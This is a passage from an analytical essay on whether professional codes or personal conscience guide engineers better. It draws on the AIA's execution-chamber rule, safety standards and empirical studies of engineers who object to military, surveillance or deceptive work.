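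A code helps Glitz if it names the act and the people to tell, and even a short code can do that for the few acts its writers care about most. The present ASCE code fits on three pages, and one line requires engineers to have "zero tolerance for bribery" and to report violations to the proper authorities. Glitz would find her answer there as quickly as in ABET's guidelines.

ASCE's ranking of five groups shows which duty comes first in a conflict, but it also makes the meaning of "the public" more important. Suppose a contractor wants to save money on scaffolding. If the scaffolders are members of the public, their safety outranks everything else in the code. If they are only the engineer's peers, the duty to "foster health and safety in the workplace" ranks below the duty to be the client's faithful agent. The code doesn't specify which they are. The nuclear engineers avoided the problem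 by adding the words "fellow workers".

### Numbers, comparisons and rehearsal

Codes leave a good deal of their content to other sources. NSPE's code, for example, lets engineers approve only documents that meet applicable standards, and technical standards can be very specific. Under structural engineers' customary safety factor of 1.67, a steel that yields at 350 megapascals may carry a stress of about 210 in service. A colleague who finds a member carrying 260 can show by simple arithmetic that the design breaks the rule, and both the colleague and the designer know that it needs a thicker member.

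Standards like this are often written after an accident. Caroline Whitbeck, a philosopher of engineering, describes a hospital patient who had a heart monitor plugged into one wall and a catheter in his heart plugged into the opposite wall. In the next room, a janitor plugged in a vacuum cleaner with a near short, which sent a current through the ground wire and killed the patient. His death showed the need for a standard for isolating medical devices from the electrical ground. Before then, even a conscientious designer might not have thought of the vacuum cleaner. Designers can now look up the rule, but it may take harm to a patient or astronaut to prompt such a standard.

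When no numerical requirement applies, an engineer can use the legal standard of care. The architects' code similarly requires members to apply the skill that architects of good standing in the same locality ordinarily apply. A designer who skips a wind calculation falls below that standard if every other firm in town performs it, but not if they all skip it. ASCE states that its own code sets no standard of care, so an engineer has to look for one elsewhere.

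The petroleum engineers' phrase, "as low as reasonably practicable", falls between a number and a comparison. In British safety law it means that whoever creates a risk must reduce it unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Suppose a $40,000 valve would remove a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people. Over forty years the valve would prevent 0.04 deaths on average (10 × 40 ÷ 10,000), at a cost of $1 million per death prevented. American regulators commonly accept costs above $10 million per death prevented, so the engineer should fit the valve. If the valve cost $40 million, the cost per death prevented would be $1 billion and she could leave it out. For costs between these, she has to judge what "grossly" means, and people near the plant may judge differently from those paying for the valve.

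An engineer can also compare a doubtful case with clear ones. Suppose a supplier offers to fly an engineer to its factory for two days to see its pumps running, just before she decides which to buy. A payment into her bank account would clearly be wrong, and sandwiches at a meeting would clearly be fine. The trip is like the payment in its value and timing, but like the sandwiches in its purpose and openness. If her employer buys the ticket, the trip no longer resembles a bribe, so she can ask her employer to pay. The method depends on agreement about the clear cases, and even that may not be enough. Jane and Daniel might agree that an engineer should not build instruments of torture and may build a robot that clears mines, but they would still disagree about which of these the missile resembles.

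Whitbeck (2004), in *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, explains why a clause such as "hold paramount" gives so little instruction. Some moral requirements, such as the ban on taking bribes, specify acts, and people can usually obey them without much expert knowledge. Responsibilities specify an end, such as safety, and professionals must use their knowledge to work out how to achieve it. She compares this to design, where some solutions are wrong but, as Schmidt also stresses, there is rarely a single right one. An acceptable solution must achieve its purpose, meet the stated requirements, be reasonably secure against mishaps and respect unstated constraints, such as people's rights.

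Whitbeck objects to teachers who present moral problems as a choice between two values, such as loyalty and safety, because this discourages students from looking for a way to satisfy both. Her approach gives Chan something to do about the retaining wall. The client has ruled out other materials, but the engineer could look for a design that uses less concrete and saves the client money, however long the wall is. This doesn't answer Chan's main question, though, because a better wall would still carry a road through the forest, and the engineer may think the road itself is wrong.

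Mary Gentile, who teaches business ethics, based her program *Giving Voice to Values* (published as a book in 2010) on the assumption that people often know what they think is right but fail to act on it because they don't know how. Students take the decision in a case as given rather than debating it, and work out what to say, to whom, and how to answer the excuses they are likely to hear. Then they practice on one another.

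Winslow Fendrucker, whose supervisor told him to "work the data over", could prepare in this way. He might expect her to say that everybody tidies up test results, or that nobody will notice. He could reply that a customer who repeats the tests will notice, and offer a report that includes every result and explains which ones he considers unreliable. He could first rehearse this with a friend and decide whom to approach if his supervisor still refuses.

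Gentile's method is the most practical form of the personal-values approach. It gives very good guidance on what to do next, but it doesn't help people choose which conviction to act on. Jane could use it to ask for a transfer, and Daniel could use it to persuade the firm to take on more missile work. Gentile reduces this problem by relying on values that most people share, such as honesty and fairness, so the method suits Fendrucker better than it suits Jane or Daniel.

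### How a conviction became a rule

Architects have argued about a question much like Jane's, and their professional body eventually answered it. Architects/Designers/Planners for Social Responsibility believed that no architect should design an execution chamber, and on August 1, 2014, it asked the American Institute of Architects to forbid its members to do so. The institute's code already said that members should uphold human rights, but only as an unenforceable aspiration. Human-rights lawyers helped draft the proposal, which covered spaces for execution, torture and "other cruel, inhuman, or degrading treatment or punishment", including prolonged solitary confinement.

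In December the institute rejected the amendment. Edelson (2015), in *AIA Rejects Ethics Amendment*, reports that its main concerns were scope and enforceability. The institute worried that a ban might bring an antitrust challenge and that architects were badly placed to make legal findings about human rights. Its chief executive said that the existing code already gave strong and clear guidance. Raphael Sperry, the campaign's president, replied that it would be easy to show what an execution chamber was for, though he conceded that solitary confinement might be harder.

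The institute reversed its position six years later. Human Rights Watch's *US Architects Join Movement Against Capital Punishment, Torture* (2020) dates the board's decision to December 11, 2020, while the Death Penalty Information Center's *National Architects Association Amends Ethics Rules to Prohibit Design of Execution Chambers* dates it to December 10. In the 2026 code, Rule 1.403 reads, "Members shall not knowingly design spaces intended for execution." Rule 1.404 bans designing spaces for torture, including indefinite or prolonged solitary confinement. The commentary defines solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and prolonged solitary confinement as more than 15 consecutive days of it.

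The rule's wording meets much of the objection from 2014. It drops the phrase about degrading treatment and replaces the vaguest remaining part with numbers from a United Nations standard on the treatment of prisoners. An architect can tell which commissions to decline, and a disciplinary panel can check the drawings. The rule is mandatory, so members who break it risk discipline, but architects don't have to join the institute.

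According to the commentary, the rule's purpose is to describe how members choose to practice, "not to address individual positions or opinions." The commentary argues that architects protect the health, safety and welfare of everyone who comes into contact with their work. In effect, the institute decided that this includes the prisoner, whereas NSPE's Board did not decide whether the people engineers protect include those Engineer Z's munitions would hit.

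Because of the change, an architect who sincerely believes in capital punishment must now decline the work or leave the institute, as Daniel would have to if engineers banned missiles. Ladd would say that the institute has made a law without settling any ethical question, and he has a point, since a supporter of the death penalty will not see the vote as a reason to change his mind. But the campaigners had to give reasons that other architects could accept and wording that a panel could apply, and Jane has not yet had to do either for her pacifism.

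### No rule applies itself

A defender of the personal-values approach can reply that somebody has to apply even the architects' rule. Kant pointed out that a rule for applying rules would need another rule to apply it, and so on without end. At some point a person must judge, without a further rule, that a case falls under the rule. The Royal Academy's guide relies on such judgment in engineering. It lists several possible responses to each case, rules out some as illegal or plainly contrary to its principles, and leaves the others to judgment.

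The reply is right that a code cannot replace an engineer's judgment, but it does not show that engineers are no better off with a rule than without one. Suppose an architect is commissioned to design the room from which witnesses watch an execution. The wording of the rule does not settle whether that room is a space "intended for execution," so she has to decide. But two architects who will never agree about capital punishment can discuss what "intended" covers, look at the plans together, and ask the institute's ethics council for its view.

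## What studies show about engineers who object to their work

Both sides of the debate about conscience and codes assume that engineers hold differing values. Davis, who thinks a shared code protects engineers who object, also assumes that objectors tend to fail on their own and that a common rule changes what people do. Researchers have tested parts of these claims with surveys, interviews and an experiment. Many of the studies are small, and several concern software developers, whom Davis did not count as engineers.

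### How far engineers' values differ

Many engineers face a choice like Jane's. Papadopoulos and Hable (2008), in *Including Questions of Military and Defense Technology in Engineering Ethics Education*, estimated from 2006 figures that about 8.8 percent of engineering work in the United States went to defense, compared with 2.8 percent of all work. In aerospace engineering the share was about 20 percent. The estimates express military purchases as full-time jobs, so the proportion of engineers who do some defense work is probably higher.

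A survey published in 2021 asked scientists and engineers which kinds of military work they would do. Its author sent the questionnaire to engineering and science departments at many British universities, to email lists and to personal contacts, but only 15 people replied. Ten worked at universities and two in industry, and 13 were men. They objected most strongly to cluster bombs and landmines, then to nuclear weapons. One was willing to do any military research or maintenance that complied with an ethical policy, and another said that every country has a right to protect itself. Others wanted whole classes of weapons abolished, or thought the money should go to socially useful work instead. More of them refused to maintain weapons systems than to develop them, which the author could not explain.

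Twelve of the 15 respondents would avoid certain kinds of employment on ethical grounds. Two had declined military work, and one of them changed jobs because of it. Another reported a threat of dismissal in a dispute involving nuclear power. One respondent would put providing for a family ahead of personal values if the two conflicted.

So people like Jane and people like Daniel both exist, but we can't tell from 15 volunteers how common each is. University staff can avoid weapons work more easily than most engineers. The author argued against military work in the same article, and people who shared that view may have been more likely to reply.

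A larger survey suggests that engineers' disagreements do not simply follow their politics. *A New Digital Divide* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports on a 2024 smartphone survey of 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley. About 80 percent of both liberals and conservatives reported ethical dilemmas at work. Most in both groups also thought that chief executives' beliefs shaped their companies' products (79 percent of liberals and 74 percent of conservatives). But developers who agree on what the problems are may still disagree about what work to refuse.

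More than half of the centrist developers in the sample were neutral or unsure about whether technology influences democracy, compared with under 20 percent of those who leaned left or right. Advice to follow one's values gives little help to someone who has no view, and it doesn't help with decisions that people don't notice. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) reports interviews with 40 developers, many of whom did not realize how many ethical decisions they made.

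Engineers' values may also differ from those of the people their work affects. Selling and Strimling (2026) conclude in *Shaping AI from within* that AI developers' values diverge significantly from the broader public's. If so, developers who judge acceptable risk by their own values may accept risks that most users would reject.

### Values that change during training

Davis holds that people learn professional standards by learning the work. The sociologist Erin Cech examined whether engineering students did in *Trained to Disengage* (2010), using yearly surveys of 245 students who entered engineering programs in 2003 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Massachusetts, Smith College and Olin College. The students rated how much various things mattered to a successful career, from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important). Between the first and third years, the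 average rating for professional and ethical responsibilities fell from 4.31 to 4.19, and the average for understanding the consequences of technology fell from 4.39 to 3.94.

Her better-known 2014 article, *Culture of disengagement in engineering education*, drew on a larger sample of more than 300 students at four institutions (NSPE, *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare*, 2014). She questioned them again 18 months after graduation (EdTech Magazine, *How technology creates culture disengagement*, 2013). She reported that concern for public welfare declined during the degree and did not recover among those who took engineering jobs. The four schools had very different histories and missions, but their students' beliefs about public welfare varied little.

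This weakens the assumption that an engineering education passes on the profession's commitment to the public. It also complicates the personal-values approach, because the values an engineer brings to her first job may be partly a product of her training. But a score of 4.19 out of 5 still means that most students thought ethics important, and a questionnaire rating does not show what anyone would do at work. The 2010 sample included only people who had started an engineering degree, and students of other subjects might have changed in the same way.

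Cech says that weak teaching caused students' concern to fall. But she measured the teaching by students' own impressions of what their programs emphasized, and students who had lost interest in ethics may have noticed less teaching about it. Students' average rating of their programs' emphasis on ethical and social issues rose slightly, from 2.81 to 2.95 out of 4, while their rating of the emphasis on policy fell.

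A preprint from August 2026 describes five undergraduates who worked on a real safety problem, how to stop people from 3D-printing small parts that turn pistols into machine guns. All five completed a short survey based on the NSPE code, and four gave interviews. They talked about care, purpose and helping people, but rarely used words from the code's first canon, such as "welfare" and "the public". The student with the strongest sense of purpose used none of those words.

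These results are presented as hypotheses for a larger study, which is appropriate because students who volunteer for a safety project probably already care about safety. Even if the pattern holds up, it will not show whether the concern comes from the profession or from home, which Davis's findings at ten Chicago firms also left open. To find out, researchers would have to ask students about their values before the students met any engineers.

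### What happens to people who object

The fullest evidence about objectors comes from *It's about power* (2023). Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on and, if so, what they did. In the summer of 2022, 115 people answered, and 21 of them gave interviews. Respondents had been writing code for 17 years on average, and 68 lived in North America. Their most common concern was military uses (17 respondents), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

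Some objections succeeded. An engineer who found a problem in safety software for construction cranes prompted a big investigation, which traced the problem to a data-entry error. Another told a hospital software manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not put patients at risk with a rushed update. The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update. A researcher who was uneasy about software for identifying faces steered the project toward the simpler task of checking whether two pictures show the same person, mostly by pointing out that the team was short of staff. His tactic resembles what Gentile's students do when they practice presenting their values persuasively.

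Others failed badly. One engineer was asked to round off map coordinates in a way that would wrongly deny some homeowners insurance. He suggested a third answer, "maybe", for houses near the boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. Another interviewee worked for a payday lender and never raised his concern because the only remedy would have been to close the company.

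Widder and colleagues found that broader objections were harder to resolve. Managers can fix a bug without giving anything up, but they can't satisfy somebody who thinks the product should not exist. Jane objects to the missile itself, so judging by these studies, she has little chance of changing the project but a better chance of getting off it. Even getting off a project was easier for senior people at firms with many projects. One respondent's company had a policy that nobody had to work on software for military use, which is close to the rule that Jane and Daniel might both support.

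The evidence for the replaceability argument is mixed. A contractor who turned down work learned that the company had hired someone else, and wished he had taken the contract and done it badly, much as George might. Another contractor heard that the client canceled the project after he left. A third, the only competent developer on his project, assumed that it had ended without him but did not know. Two respondents did what the NSPE Board condemned in its case about silent dissent. One deliberately built a poor tool for evading spam filters, and the other only pretended to finish a task.

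The one case that comes close to testing Davis's claim that a code protects objectors gives it little support. An aid worker who wanted to stop a flawed job-matching service quoted the organization's code of ethics to its senior managers. The worker also described a director who said that the contract made firing impossible, but that a career in the sector was "pretty much over". However, this was an employer's code, and Davis means one that colleagues throughout a profession would defend.

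More practical advantages usually helped people object, such as savings, parents who could take them in, or skills the firm could not easily replace. Children, debts and work visas made objecting harder. One interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers on American visas may have to leave the country if they don't find another job quickly. Davis seems right that objectors need support, but in these accounts it rarely came from the profession. Hardly any participants mentioned unions, and one who tried to organize a union did it alone.

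The study by Widder and colleagues cannot show how often objections succeed. They recruited people who already had concerns, so engineers who saw nothing wrong with their work are missing, and nobody checked the participants' accounts with employers. Some engineers who gave in may also have preferred not to write about it.

Miklian and Hoelscher give a rough idea of how many engineers would give in. They asked their 421 developers what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens. Seventy-four percent said they would still build it, and 26 percent said they would refuse or raise it with someone more senior. Suppose one engineer at a firm refuses and each of her colleagues independently has a 26 percent chance of doing the same. The chance that the next two both refuse is about 7 percent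 (0.26 × 0.26), so her manager will almost certainly find someone willing. Davis fears this situation for a lone objector, and the replaceability argument is strongest here.

The sample was not random, and the question was hypothetical, using the example of a feature that might have innocent uses. The 26 percent includes people who would complain to a senior manager but might then build the feature anyway. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that developers comply because of job pressure, a sense of duty, or a belief that someone else would do the work, but they did not ask developers why.

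People's willingness to refuse probably also depends on the job market. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees thought software engineers had a special duty to be difficult about ethics, because even in the 2008 crash the engineers he knew found new jobs within a week or two. By early 2026, Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, saw more fear. He said in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) that people wondered whether they could find another job at all.

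No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tracked what happened to people who refused work. Known cases tend to be famous. According to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), Google fired the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 while she was trying to publish a paper on the harms of large language models, although Google described her departure as a resignation. Such cases are a poor guide to what usually happens because they attract attention by ending in a public quarrel.

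### Whether a code changes decisions

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, says its code of ethics is meant as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development*. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

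Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, seven of them based on questions that programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any of the 11, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software lowered the emissions of diesel cars only when it detected an official test. The table shows how many participants said they would write software to evade a test.

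| Group | Would write it | Unsure | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students shown the code | 5 | 1 | 23 |
| Students not shown the code | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| Professionals shown the code | 21 | 1 | 27 |
| Professionals not shown the code | 21 | 3 | 32 |

Forty-three percent of the professionals who saw the code said they would write the software, against 38 percent of those who did not see it. With groups this small, the usual margin of error runs from a 13-point reduction to a 24-point increase in the share willing to write it. A large benefit from the code is therefore unlikely in this case, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. The code also did not make the professionals' answers more alike, which weakens the argument that codes make engineers predictable.

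The comparison was also demanding, because the group without the code had heard that their company cared about ethics. The study therefore compared a specific document with a general appeal to do right, which is roughly the choice between a code and conscience, and the results favored neither. But participants reported only what they would do, and nobody's job or reputation was at stake.

The participants' isolation matters most for Davis's argument, which depends on colleagues following the same rule. A developer who reads a code alone and then answers a questionnaire has no such colleagues. Only 39 of the 105 professionals said they already knew that the ACM had a code, so it can hardly have been a convention among them. The experiment weakens the idea that a written code guides people by itself, but not Davis's claim about shared practice.

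Knowing about a real scandal may have more effect. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen affair would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. But the researchers did not choose which students knew about it, and those who follow the news may already have been more careful. Only one professional mentioned the scandal.

McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies, mostly of business decisions, in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. Nobody appears to have repeated the McNamara experiment since. Even so, *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites it among the evidence that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. This is a stronger claim than McNamara and colleagues made, since they concluded only that they had found no evidence of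 an influence.

### Comparisons that nobody has made

None of these researchers compared objectors backed by a professional rule with those who were not, so Davis's central claim about protection remains untested. A study could follow engineers who refuse military work at firms with an opt-out policy, like the one a respondent described to Widder and colleagues, and at similar firms without one. It would record how many engineers refused, whether they were still employed and had been promoted a few years later, and whether the firm finished the work anyway. The results would be relevant to both the right to refuse without punishment and the replaceability argument.

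Critics of the personal-values approach also assume that engineers who rely on conscience decide less consistently than engineers who share a rule. Researchers could easily test this with two cases from the NSPE Board, the machinery that might kill people nearby and Engineer Z's munitions equipment. Some groups of engineers would work from the code and others from their own values, and each group would have to agree on an answer. If the code helps, the groups using it should agree with one another more often than the other groups do about the machinery, but no more often about the munitions, which the code doesn't cover.
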